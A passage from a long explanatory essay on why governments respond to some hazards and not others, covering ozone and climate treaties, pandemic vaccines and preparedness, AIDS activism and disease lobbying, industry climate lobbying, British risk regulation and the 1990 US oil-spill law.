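In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Daniel Magraw, a US government official for most of the 1990s, disputes Sunstein's account of Kyoto. He writes that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong part in American policy. Government positions came out of bargaining between departments with different legal duties, he says, and Congress was bitterly partisan and hostile to regulation. One of his staff asked President Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto. Bush said it wouldn't be "cool", according to everyone who was there, though they remember the exact wording differently.

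That answer is consistent with almost any motive. Magraw's better evidence is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the Senate had still not approved even though the military, industry, environmental groups and two presidents supported it. If senators would not ratify a treaty with such broad support, the expected cost of Kyoto cannot be the whole reason they opposed it.

Reiner Grundmann, who studies the relation between science and policy, makes a similar objection about Montreal. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he says that a coalition of scientists and officials from the EPA, NASA, the State Department and elsewhere forced the treaty through despite long resistance from Reagan's White House. He thinks luck also helped, including the election of Greens to the German parliament. Sunstein's best evidence for the other side is a study in which Reagan's economic advisers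 found that preventing the deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Sunstein quotes an insider who called the study a "major break" in the administration's internal dispute.

That insider was Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and Grundmann relies on the same man's book. The two accounts are easier to combine than Grundmann suggests. A coalition wanted strict controls, had opponents in the White House, and won partly because the economists' figures supported it. Winning would have been much harder if a study had shown a loss of $313 billion. Low costs removed the best argument against the treaty, though they did not produce it. Grundmann also says that substitutes appeared quickly and that phasing out CFCs was much easier than industry had claimed. He disputes how much the cost calculation mattered, which doesn't weaken the case that an available fix was important.

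Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, of the Congressional Budget Office, agree with Sunstein that expected costs and benefits shape what governments do. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, they object to his proposed solution and his numbers. Sunstein suggested bringing China into a climate treaty by giving it spare emission permits to sell. This would make the treaty more attractive to China by making it less attractive to the United States, which would have to buy the permits.

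The objection to the numbers matters more for other hazards, such as global warming. Nordhaus and Boyer asked experts how likely it was that warming would destroy a quarter of the world's income, then multiplied that probability by the loss. A 2% chance of losing 25% of income becomes an average loss of 0.5%, which looks like a mild recession. Yet people buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average loss, because they could not bear to lose the house. Orszag and Dinan suggest treating emission cuts the same way, as a payment to reduce the risk of a much larger loss.

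Magraw goes further and calls cost-benefit estimates for Kyoto meaningless, because nobody can predict a sudden change in ocean currents or put a price on its effects. He also argues that Kyoto was only a first step. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich ones showed they would cut their own emissions, so the benefits of any later treaties belonged in the calculation too.

None of this refutes Sunstein's claim about what American leaders believed, but it limits how much the theory can predict. The EPA's figures for ozone could be wrong by a factor of 100 without changing the answer, but for a hazard with a small chance of catastrophe, each side can produce a calculation that supports it.

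### Must the fix exist beforehand?

If attention only helps when a remedy is ready, demanding action on a hazard that lacks one does little good. Sunstein and others believe that substitutes for CFCs came before the treaty. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). She listed 14 chemicals that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and counted how many American patents and scientific articles mentioned them each year. She compared them with a group of hazardous air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone.

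There were few patents or articles on the substitutes before 1987, and the numbers were hardly growing. After the treaty, both rose steeply. Measured against the comparison group, patents increased by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, put the increases at 135% and 180%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods show a large rise.

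The number of patents climbed gradually over several years after the treaty. If companies had been keeping earlier discoveries secret until the treaty, they should have filed a burst of patents immediately afterwards. Consumer pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because patents rose about as much for chemicals that had no use in household appliances. The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the new evidence about ozone that appeared within months of it, because companies could have read either as a sign that stricter rules were coming.

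Dugoua's results are consistent with the story about HFC-134a. Chemists had known about many of these molecules for decades but did not know how to make them cheaply in large quantities, whether they were safe, or whether existing machines could run on them. Manufacturers had begun working on these questions in the 1970s but stopped because nobody would buy the resulting chemicals. They resumed the work when the treaty created a market.

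The Montreal Protocol also required little at first. Members agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and they could achieve part of that by recycling the gas and wasting less of it. Research then made deeper cuts cheaper, so in 1990 and 1992 governments could agree to phase CFCs out completely. But *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) emphasises how much power companies had in dealing with regulators because they controlled the technology.

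Solar panels and batteries are a second test. American engineers built a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but solar power remained too expensive for most uses for half a century. In 2000, Germany began guaranteeing solar producers a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and other governments paid people to install panels long before the panels made financial sense on their own. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell from about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about 4 cents in 2024. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, found that the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025.

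At these prices, the old estimates of the cost of cutting emissions look far too high. Cheap batteries also weaken Legal Planet's objection that solar power is no real replacement for fossil fuels because it is intermittent, since they can store it. But climate policy is only part of the reason prices fell. Laptop and phone makers created the first large market for lithium batteries, and Chinese factories drove down the price of both solar panels and batteries. Cheap alternatives have also not been enough to eliminate fossil fuels. The Global Carbon Project expected carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to reach another record in 2025. Most governments have created demand for alternatives to fossil fuels but have not banned the fuels, whereas with CFCs governments did both.

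So a fix does not have to be ready when the public becomes alarmed. In both cases, though, engineers already knew roughly what the fix would look like, and the effort went into making it cheap and reliable. The cases are weaker evidence that money and rules can produce a fix when nobody knows what kind would work.

### Vaccines and preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 allows a comparison between two responses to the same disease. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December American regulators had authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech that was 95% effective in its main trial. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated that they prevented far fewer, about 2.5 million between 2020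 and 2024, but even that would be a major success.

The mRNA covid-19 vaccine was a fix that was nearly available when the pandemic began. Lalani and colleagues (2023) found in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* that the American government had spent $337 million on the relevant research in the decades before the pandemic. It then spent more than $31 billion in about two years, including about $29 billion on doses. Governments created a market that made the vaccine worth finishing, as they had with substitutes for CFCs. Pfizer's vaccine brought in about $37 billion in 2021.

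Preparing for the next pandemic attracted far less money. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and early warning, but Congress never funded the plan. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparedness, including more than $10 billion in new international aid. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created that year to provide some of that aid, asked donors for $2 billion in 2024 and received pledges for about half that amount.

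Since then, governments have withdrawn some of their existing support. In May 2025 WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than its staff had first proposed. They also adopted a pandemic agreement, but left the most disputed part, on sharing virus samples and vaccines, for later talks. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026.

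Pandemic preparedness looks like very good value. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. If a pandemic that costly comes once every 50 years, the average loss is $276 billion a year, and spending $31 billion a year on preparedness pays for itself if it prevents about a ninth of that loss. The 50-year interval is an assumption, but the loss estimate leaves out deaths.

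Both responses concerned the same virus, so dread of the disease cannot explain why one did so much better, but the difference in remedies can. A vaccine is a single product with a known price, and a government that bought it in 2020 could see the benefit within months. Preparedness requires laboratories, trained staff, stockpiles and disease monitoring in nearly 200 countries. A government pays for these now, shares the benefit with everyone else, and may have nothing to show for it before the next election, because the outbreaks they stop never make the news.

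Vaccines and preparedness differed in timing and in who could profit, so the comparison is imperfect. Governments bought vaccines while people were frightened but considered preparedness mostly after the vaccines had reduced that fear. The vaccines' success therefore helped end the attention that preparedness depended on. Vaccine makers also stood to gain billions of dollars in sales, which gave them a strong reason to keep officials interested. No company could expect comparable sales from preventing a pandemic.

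## The case for organised interests: patients, activists and industry

The political explanation, based on cases like that of the vaccine makers, is that alarm fades for almost every hazard, and what happens next depends on who still has a reason to attend the hearings. They may be patients who will die without a treatment or companies that will lose money under a new law, but for some hazards there is no such group.

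### Who has a reason to organise

In the 1970s the American political scientist James Q. Wilson worked out a way to predict who would organise around a policy, based on whether its costs and benefits fall on a small group or spread across the population (Gustavsson 1980, *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*). If a safety rule cost ten companies $100 million and brought $300 million in benefits to 300 million people, the country would gain $200 million overall. But each company would lose $10 million, enough to justify hiring lobbyists to oppose the rule, while each citizen would gain only one dollar, too little to justify even calling a politician to support it.

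Costs and benefits can each be concentrated or diffuse, which gives four combinations. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* lists Wilson's names for them, and the table adds a hazard for each.

| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Example | Who organises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client politics | Research on AIDS, paid for by taxpayers | Patients |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety rules for cars | Carmakers |
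| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Limits on toxic chemicals at work | Employers and unions |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | A national earthquake programme, paid for by taxpayers | Hardly anyone |

Organised interests do not always win. Wilson pointed out that Congress passed car safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised businesses. In such cases a politician or campaigner, whom Wilson called an "entrepreneur", can gain by fighting an unpopular opponent on the public's behalf. General Motors became such an opponent in 1966, when it had to apologise to a Senate committee because private detectives working for it had investigated Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had written a book about dangerous cars. Wilson saw a risk that, because a bill that depends on outrage needs a villain, its supporters may choose the remedy that keeps people angry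 over the one that best fits the problem.

When both sides organise, they tend to bargain over who will control the rules. *Institutional Choice and Social Regulation* (Majone, 1981) gives the example of the American workplace safety law of 1970. Unions most wanted the Department of Labor, which they regarded as an ally, to set the standards, and they made concessions on other points to get this.

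Earthquakes have no comparable lobby. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call natural disaster policy "policy without publics", because progress depends on technical experts. PreventionWeb reports that Americans give local earthquake prevention a low priority even where earthquakes are relatively common, although there is some evidence that they reward politicians who pay for relief afterwards.

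*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text, criticises Wilson's starting point because politics partly decides who bears a policy's costs, so the costs cannot simply explain the politics. It therefore looks at whether each side has organised, meaning that its members understand their interests, agree on a practical programme, act together, and can reward or punish politicians. Future victims of gun violence cannot do any of this because they don't yet know who they are. The same is true of the people a damaged ozone layer would have killed in 2100 and those the next pandemic will kill.

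Wilson also partly accepted the view that fear decides. He thought organised groups could rarely put a wholly new policy on the agenda by themselves, and that this usually took a dramatic event, unusual leadership or a slow change in opinion. *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from 1968, when a coal mine explosion in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. The explosion drew attention to workplace safety, and labour advocates who were already campaigning for it could then point out that more Americans were dying at work each year than in Vietnam.

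### How AIDS patients became a constituency

American doctors reported the first cases of what became known as AIDS in June 1981, among young gay men in Los Angeles. The later effort is surprising because most early patients belonged to a group that many Americans despised. But gay men in New York and San Francisco already had newspapers, clinics and political clubs, so they could organise faster than patients who had never met. A group in New York founded Gay Men's Health Crisis in early 1982 to care for the sick and press for help. In March 1987 others founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, which specialised in disruptive protest.

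That same month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug for AIDS, which cost about $10,000 a year. In the main trial, researchers had given AZT to 145 patients and a placebo to 137. They stopped the trial early, when 19 people on the placebo and one on AZT had died.

The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how activists learned enough science to argue about such trials. Iris Long, a chemist who had worked in the drug industry, taught ACT UP members how laboratories and regulators operated. Mark Harrington, who had no scientific training, compiled a glossary of the terms he didn't understand. Members then read trial protocols, attended conferences and questioned researchers in technical terms.

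Some of their objections were moral, such as those to giving dying people a placebo. Others were about the quality of the results. Desperate patients were sharing pills so that everyone got at least some of the drug, or paying chemists to find out whether they had the placebo. Many trials also barred people from taking medicines that prevented deadly infections, so patients had to lie or risk their lives. A trial that patients could accept would therefore produce better data. This argument persuaded several leading researchers, including Anthony Fauci, who directed AIDS research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

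In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. About a week later the agency announced a faster route to approval for drugs against life-threatening diseases. The protest does not fully explain the decision, because a White House task force that wanted lighter regulation had already asked for such rules. Drug companies wanted them too. AIDS activists and business were therefore pushing for the same change, and patients who might later be harmed by a badly tested drug had no organisation to oppose it.

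Other changes followed more directly from the activists' work. From 1989 more than 20,000 people received the experimental drug ddI outside its formal trials, under a scheme that activists had proposed. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 because the drug improved patients' immune cell counts, without waiting to see whether they lived longer. In 1992 the agency made this kind of approval a regular procedure. By then activists also sat on the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials.

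NIH spending on AIDS research rose from about $3 million in 1982 to $64 million in 1985, $261 million in 1987 and about $740 million in 1990. It reached $1.5 billion in 1997, more than a tenth of the agency's budget. Much of the early growth came before ACT UP existed. Older gay organisations were already lobbying, but the film star Rock Hudson also announced in 1985 that he had AIDS, and many heterosexuals began to fear infection. It is easier to credit activists with sustaining the funding through the 1990s than with starting it.

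AIDS activists had the least influence where patients had the least power. People who injected drugs made up about a quarter of American AIDS cases, and clean needles were a cheap way to prevent infection. Congress nevertheless barred federal money for needle exchanges in 1988 and kept the ban for two decades. Some ACT UP members handed out needles illegally, but drug users had no lobby comparable to gay men's. Organised interests helped to decide which parts of the epidemic got money, as well as how much money there was.

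### Before the drugs worked

Pressure could not produce an effective treatment before scientists understood how to make one. AZT blocks an enzyme that HIV needs, but HIV mutates and becomes resistant. In Concorde, a large European trial reported in 1993, people who started AZT before they had symptoms lived no longer than those who waited. More than 250,000 Americans died of AIDS between the founding of ACT UP and the end of 1995.

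By 1994 several activists had changed their minds about fast drug approval. That year the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to approve a new drug, saquinavir, too quickly. Its members wanted a trial with thousands of patients to test whether the drug prolonged life. Other activists were furious, and the FDA approved saquinavir on limited evidence in December 1995.

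Saquinavir was the first protease inhibitor, a drug that blocks a second enzyme of the virus. Scientists had worked out that enzyme's structure in 1989, which helped companies design molecules to fit it. The approach depended on research into similar viruses that had begun long before AIDS. When doctors combined protease inhibitors with older drugs in 1996, the virus could no longer develop resistance so easily. American deaths from AIDS fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to about 20,000 in 1998.

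That fall gives a rough idea of how many lives faster approval could save. Once treatment prevented 30,000 deaths a year, getting it to patients a month sooner saved about 2,500 lives. The FDA took only 42 days to approve the protease inhibitor indinavir in 1996, using procedures that activists had helped to create. The same procedures had saved far fewer people when they were used for ddI in 1991, because ddI was a much weaker drug.

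### What advocacy did for other diseases

AIDS activists also changed how other patients behaved. In 1984 Rose Kushner, an advocate for breast cancer research, complained that the NIH was spending about $11,000 on each AIDS patient and $400 on each breast cancer patient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds*. The number of large non-profits campaigning on diseases rose from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

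That count comes from the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, whose *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012) is the main attempt to measure what such groups achieve. She followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. The University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded* describes how she combined government research budgets with the tax records of disease charities, testimony in Congress and the number of people each disease killed. This let her see whether funding for a disease rose after its advocates became more active, and not only whether diseases with large charities also had large research budgets.

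Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports that $1,000 more in lobbying for a disease was associated, on average, with $25,000 more in research money for it the next year. The lobbying may not have caused the increase, since a promising discovery could attract donors, lobbyists and government scientists all at once. The science writer Virginia Hughes, quoted in The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013), says the data cannot separate cause from effect.

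*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a study of lobbying over rare diseases, suggests a more modest total effect. According to NYU Stern's summary, lobbying accounted for 3% to 15% of new NIH spending on rare diseases. It worked particularly well when scientists had recently made progress on the disease or deaths from it had risen. AIDS fits this pattern, since its activists achieved most when there were promising drugs to test.

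Patients with stigmatised diseases gained less. Best found that funding for lung cancer, which people associate with smoking, and liver cancer, which they associate with alcohol and hepatitis, rose more slowly than their death rates and advocacy would predict. She argues that advocates taught Congress to see patients as the beneficiaries of research, and that legislators then began to ask, in effect, which patients deserved it. AIDS is the major exception, and shows that a stigmatised group can overcome this disadvantage if it organises unusually well. Pancreatic cancer patients face a harder problem, because most die too soon after diagnosis to campaign.

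Yet advocacy also improved targeting in one respect. When other groups complained that AIDS received far more "dollars per death", members of Congress pressed the NIH to pay more attention to how many people each disease killed. Best found that funding became more closely related to deaths over the period she studied.

Best's dissertation, *Illnesses as Interests*, finds that successful campaigns tended to help other diseases too, although diseases mainly affecting women and racial minorities, except breast cancer, lost part of their share of funding. The total was growing, so a smaller share could still mean more money. *Budget Battles* (Best, 2019) adds that medical research often beat more controversial programmes in the competition for funding, including programmes that redistribute income. The programmes that lost out may therefore have been outside medicine, which a study of 53 diseases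 would not detect.

### Does research money follow the burden of disease?

If advocates influence research budgets, funding might have little to do with how much harm each disease does. Carter and Gevorkian (2024) argue in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* that the link is indeed weak. They compared each disease's share of NIH funding with its share of five measures of harm in 13 years between 1994 and 2019. The measures were new cases, existing cases, deaths, years of life lost, and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health.

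The main analysis covered 26 of the 27 conditions, leaving out AIDS because it received so much money relative to its small American burden. Among those 26, DALYs accounted for an average of only 13% of the variation in funding, and deaths for about 6%. With AIDS included, the average share of variation explained across all the measures fell below 0.5%.

Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) reached almost the opposite conclusion. Across 107 diseases in 2008, they found a strong relationship between NIH funding and the deaths and hospital admissions each disease caused. Hospital admissions may be more closely related to funding than the measures Carter and Gevorkian used. But both studies counted deaths, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain the different results.

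The number and kind of diseases studied also affect the result. A list of 107 can include many uncommon diseases, while a list of 27 consists mostly of familiar ones. In an invented example, five diseases kill 100, 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 people a year, and receive $2 million, $10 million, $100 million, $400 million and $100 million respectively. Funding rises with deaths across the three least deadly diseases. Across the three deadliest there is no relationship, because the deadliest receives the same amount as the third deadliest, so a researcher who studied only those three would conclude that deaths do not affect funding.

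Researchers can reach the same disagreement from identical data if they use different statistical methods. In a straight comparison of the five diseases, deaths account for only 16% of the variation in funding, because the $400 million disease dominates the result. If the researcher takes logarithms first, which compares diseases by ratio, the figure is 88%. A larger sample also makes a weak relationship easier to detect. By the usual test, a relationship must account for about 15% of the variation among 26 diseases before a researcher can rule out chance, but only about 4% among 107.

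An older study shows how much these choices matter. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* reports that researchers in 1999 compared 29 conditions and found that DALYs explained 39% of the variation in funding. Carter and Gevorkian took their figures for the 1990s from that study, but with their own method DALYs never explained more than 23% in any year. Most likely, diseases that kill very many people get more money than diseases that kill few, but the division among the major diseases depends much more on history and politics.

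A close match between research funding and burden of disease would not prove that the money was well spent, either. Like the EPA's 1987 ranking, burden of disease measures how large a problem is, not how much more research could reduce it. AIDS research also helped other patients, because some of the drugs it produced led to treatments for hepatitis C. Alzheimer's disease is more worrying, because Congress greatly increased research funding for it from 2016 though its share of the burden had hardly changed. Carter and Gevorkian report that NIH staff struggled to handle the sudden increase and that some researchers added mentions of Alzheimer's to grant applications that were barely related to it.

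### The Global Climate Coalition

Limits on greenhouse gases belong in the same part of Wilson's scheme as car safety, because the costs fall on a few industries and the benefits go to billions of people, many not yet born. In 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) to represent those industries. Its members included Exxon, Shell, General Motors, Ford, and associations of coal, electricity and chemical companies.

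The coalition lobbied Congress, sent representatives to international negotiations, publicised studies of what emission cuts would cost, and told journalists that the science was too uncertain to justify limits. In 1996 it accused Benjamin Santer, the lead author of a chapter in a United Nations climate assessment, of improperly removing doubts from the text. Santer and his colleagues replied that they had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, as the rules required.

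The coalition's own experts had told it something different. In 1995, a technical committee advised members that the basic science of human influence on climate was "well established and cannot be denied", Andrew Revkin reported in the New York Times in 2009. The committee thought the size of future warming was uncertain. But in its draft, the committee also explained why the popular arguments against human-caused warming were unconvincing, and the coalition left that part out of the version it circulated.

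The GCC's budget in 1997 was only $1.68 million, according to tax records that Revkin cites. An allied group of businesses spent about $13 million that year on advertisements against the Kyoto Protocol, emphasising that it exempted developing countries and would raise energy prices. In *The climate lobby* (2018), the sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on climate lobbying in Congress between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel, electricity and transport companies together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. Some electricity companies supported limits on emissions, however, so not all of the industry spending was opposition.

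The effect of the spending is harder to show. The Senate voted against a Kyoto-style treaty in July 1997, before the advertising campaign began, and labour unions that feared for their members' jobs also opposed the treaty. In 2001 State Department officials wrote in notes for a meeting with the GCC that President Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's advice. That is unusually direct evidence, though officials have reason to flatter their visitors.

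*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019) gives the best estimate of how lobbying affected a single bill. The House of Representatives passed a national limit on greenhouse gases in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode looked at how companies' share prices moved when the prediction-market odds of such a law changed, and inferred how much investors expected each company to gain or lose. They then compared those stakes with what each company spent on lobbying. They estimated that lobbying by both sides together reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. The calculation depends on a model of how lobbying changes votes, but it is believable that lobbying had a real effect on a bill that might well have failed anyway.

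Industry can also influence what politicians believe a policy will cost. Benjamin Franta shows in *Weaponizing economics* (2022) that the American Petroleum Institute paid consultants for studies that estimated the costs of climate policies but left out the benefits. This complicates Sunstein's account of Kyoto, although the industry did not invent the problem, since Nordhaus and Boyer's academic estimates pointed the same way. But a well-funded campaign can still shape the views of politicians who have only a rough idea of the costs. CFC producers, by contrast, stopped resisting once a treaty offered them a market for substitutes.

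### When opponents improve a policy

Companies often know more than regulators about what a rule will cost and whether it will work. Some of the criticism of the Kyoto Protocol was sound, since it exempted China from its emissions limits and China is now by far the largest emitter of carbon dioxide. The Paris Agreement of 2015 called for a climate plan from every country. However, the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) used Kyoto's weakness as a reason to do nothing instead of campaigning for a stronger treaty.

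Opponents of regulation also helped to spread cost-benefit analysis. President Reagan required it for major new rules in 1981, as part of what Eisner and colleagues call an assault on the regulatory agencies. President Clinton kept the requirement, and it has survived under both parties. Cost-benefit analysis does not always favour business, as the Reagan administration's own study of CFCs showed.

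The same scrutiny can delay rules that were right in the first place. Majone reports that in the 1970s industry and some independent researchers challenged the EPA's air pollution standards because the evidence was inconclusive. The agency became more cautious. It had expected to have the evidence for a sulphate standard by 1980 or 1981, but began to warn that the standard might not appear until 1983 or later.

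Benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, shows both effects. In 1978 the American workplace safety agency cut the legal limit in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court threw out the new limit because the agency had not shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. The court's demand was reasonable, and the agency has had to quantify risks ever since. In 1987, after doing this for benzene, it set the limit at one part per million again. In the nine years between the two rules, employers could legally expose workers to ten times that level.

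## The case that institutions matter more than the hazard

American regulators took nine years to bring back a strict limit on benzene in workplaces. In Britain, hardly anyone measured benzene in street air until the 1990s, about twenty years after scientists had identified it as a cause of cancer. According to the institutional explanation, a hazard's features are little help in predicting what a government will do unless one also knows which agencies are responsible for it, which experts advise them, and what proposals already exist when the public becomes alarmed.

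In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon found that specialists in Washington work on favourite remedies for years and wait for a problem to attach them to. A crisis opens what he called a policy window, a chance to get a remedy adopted. The window usually closes before anyone can design a new remedy, so an existing one has a great advantage, even if it fits the hazard badly.

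### Radon, dogs, pesticides and benzene

One way to test whether the hazard determines the response is to predict, from the hazard alone, how much a government should do about it. Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) tried this in *Explaining risk regulation regimes* for four British risks: radon in homes, dangerous dogs, pesticide residues in food and water, and benzene in the air. They hypothesised that the state does the minimum needed to correct failures in the market and the courts. It would therefore step in only where people would find it very expensive to learn about a risk or to avoid it themselves. For example, the state would have little to do about radon, because a homeowner can buy a cheap test, but more to do about benzene, because a pedestrian cannot test the air in every street or sue every driver.

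The study compared this prediction with how the government actually gathered information, set standards and changed people's behaviour. Only the case of dogs came close to fitting it. In the other cases the state did more than the hypothesis predicted in some respects and less in others. Public opinion and well-organised interest groups both seemed to influence the results, sometimes in opposite directions. The study therefore supports the explanations based on fear and interests at least as much as the one based on institutions. It undermines the idea that the nature of a risk settles how strictly a government regulates it.

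Hood, Rothstein and Robert Baldwin extended the comparison to nine risks in their book *The Government of Risk* (2001). According to *Brief book review*, the book covers three substances in two settings each: radon at home and at work, benzene in the air and at work, and pesticides in food and in drinking water. The researchers found large differences in regulation even within one country. British employers, for instance, had a legal duty to control radon above a certain level, while homeowners got only advice, even though radon does most of its damage in homes. The likely reason is that Britain already had inspectors for workplaces but none for private houses.

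### How agencies avoid blame

Agencies also have interests of their own. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, studied how British organisations reacted when outsiders demanded more openness about risks. Of the six risks they examined, only three had attracted strong pressure: pesticides, benzene in the air, and the release from prison of people who had sexually abused children. Much of what the organisations did can be explained as an attempt to limit blame and legal liability. They delayed, denied that there was a problem, prepared excuses in advance, moved responsibility elsewhere, or adopted checklists to prove later that staff had followed the rules. A few stopped providing a service.

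For benzene, central government made local councils responsible for checking air quality and set a target that did not take effect until 2004. It expected cleaner engines and fuels to have achieved most of the required reduction by then.

Trying to avoid blame sometimes led officials to do useful work. A 1997 law required the police to keep a register of child sex offenders, which made it easier to blame officials if someone on it offended again. Police, probation officers and social workers responded by sharing information and making decisions together, which spread the blame but also meant that each of them knew more about the people they were supervising. Fear of blame also led officials to classify many offenders as high risk, and some councils then refused to house them. Meanwhile, most of the danger to children came from family members, who received little attention in the public debate.

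Pesticides in British drinking water provide the best evidence that institutions matter, because the water suppliers changed owners while the hazard stayed the same. In 1980 the European Community limited pesticides in drinking water to 0.1 parts per billion, which in practice meant almost none. British officials at first assumed that their water complied. When research showed that much of it did not, ministers let the state-owned suppliers exceed the limit as long as they met looser limits based on health. In 1989 the government sold the water companies of England and Wales. Ministers were no longer directly responsible for breaches, and new rules required the companies to test for pesticides, publish the results and plan how to deal with them. The companies spent about £2 billion on this and passed the whole cost on to their customers, who had no other supplier.

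Pesticides had not become more dangerous in 1989, so the hazard cannot explain the change, but European law, as well as the new institutions, was pushing Britain towards compliance. It is also doubtful whether the £2 billion was useful effort, because the government's scientific advisers had said that most of the breaches were no threat to health. The government didn't want to pay, so it had a reason to welcome this advice. But if the advice was right, the new institutions produced a great deal of effort that did very little to improve safety.

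Hood and Rothstein call their conclusions tentative because they studied only a handful of cases. They measured how open the organisations became and did not try to measure how many people were harmed.

### What *Policy Shock* found

*Policy Shock* (2017) contains ten case studies of government responses to offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out that some crises lead to little regulation, and suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples. Regulation can also arrive without a crisis, as the American programme against acid rain did in 1990. The editors mostly chose crises that were followed by some regulation, so the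 book can show how reforms took shape but not how often crises lead to reform.

*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), a talk about the project, lists what separates significant reform from cosmetic reform. The first item is how much work the government had already put into reforms that opponents had blocked, which is close to Kingdon's point. But much of the list concerns the crisis itself: how severe it was, whether it had villains and victims, whether people felt it could happen to them, and whether similar crises kept occurring. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener 2014) also says that the response depends on both the type of crisis and the system already in place. *Policy Shock* therefore makes a more modest claim than the one that institutions matter more than the hazard.

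There is also some doubt about how much ready-made proposals matter. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major American laws, from the one that created the Federal Reserve in 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020. Campaigners had proposals ready, but these changed substantially on their way through Congress. If that is typical, having a proposal ready gives its supporters a part in the negotiations but does not guarantee that Congress will pass what they proposed.

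### The American oil-spill law of 1990

Walter Jones, a congressman from North Carolina, introduced the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act eight days before the Exxon Valdez oil spill, according to *30 Years Ago*, a history by NOAA, the US government's ocean agency. The tanker hit a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress passed the act in August 1990 without a single vote against it, though people usually credit the spill for the law.

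The bill was already old by then, as Jones (1989) explained in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*. After large spills off England in 1967 and California in 1969, Congress made spillers pay for clean-up, but only up to a low limit, and created a federal clean-up fund. Later laws on the Alaska pipeline, offshore ports and offshore drilling each added another fund with its own rules. In 1975 the Ford administration proposed a single system to replace them. The House of Representatives passed some version of it in five of the seven Congresses before 1989, but none became law.

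The main obstacle was a stalemate over whether the federal rules would override state laws. According to Eisner (2014), in *Crisis, Policy Learning, and the Emergence of a Regime for Oil Spill*, oil companies, shippers and insurers wanted one national limit on what a spiller could owe, but coastal states that had no limit blocked this in the Senate.

More spills did not break the deadlock. The tanker Argo Merchant leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil off Massachusetts in 1976, and a Mexican well leaked at least 125 million from 1979. The toxic waste crisis at Love Canal set the oil bill back. Congress attached the oil provisions to its new toxic waste law in 1980, then dropped them in the final negotiations. Congress still copied the waste law's liability rules from existing oil-spill law, and the law became known as "Superfund", a nickname first used for the proposed oil fund. The remedy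 officials had developed for oil spills was ready when the public became alarmed about toxic waste.

The table compares the main parts of the 1990 act with what existed before the Exxon Valdez spill.

| Provision | Before the spill | In the 1990 act |
|---|---|---|
| One clean-up and compensation fund, paid for by the oil industry | In the 1976 House bill, at $200 million | About $1 billion |
| Tax on oil to pay for the fund | Passed in 1986 at 1.3 cents a barrel, but on hold until Congress created the fund | 5 cents a barrel |
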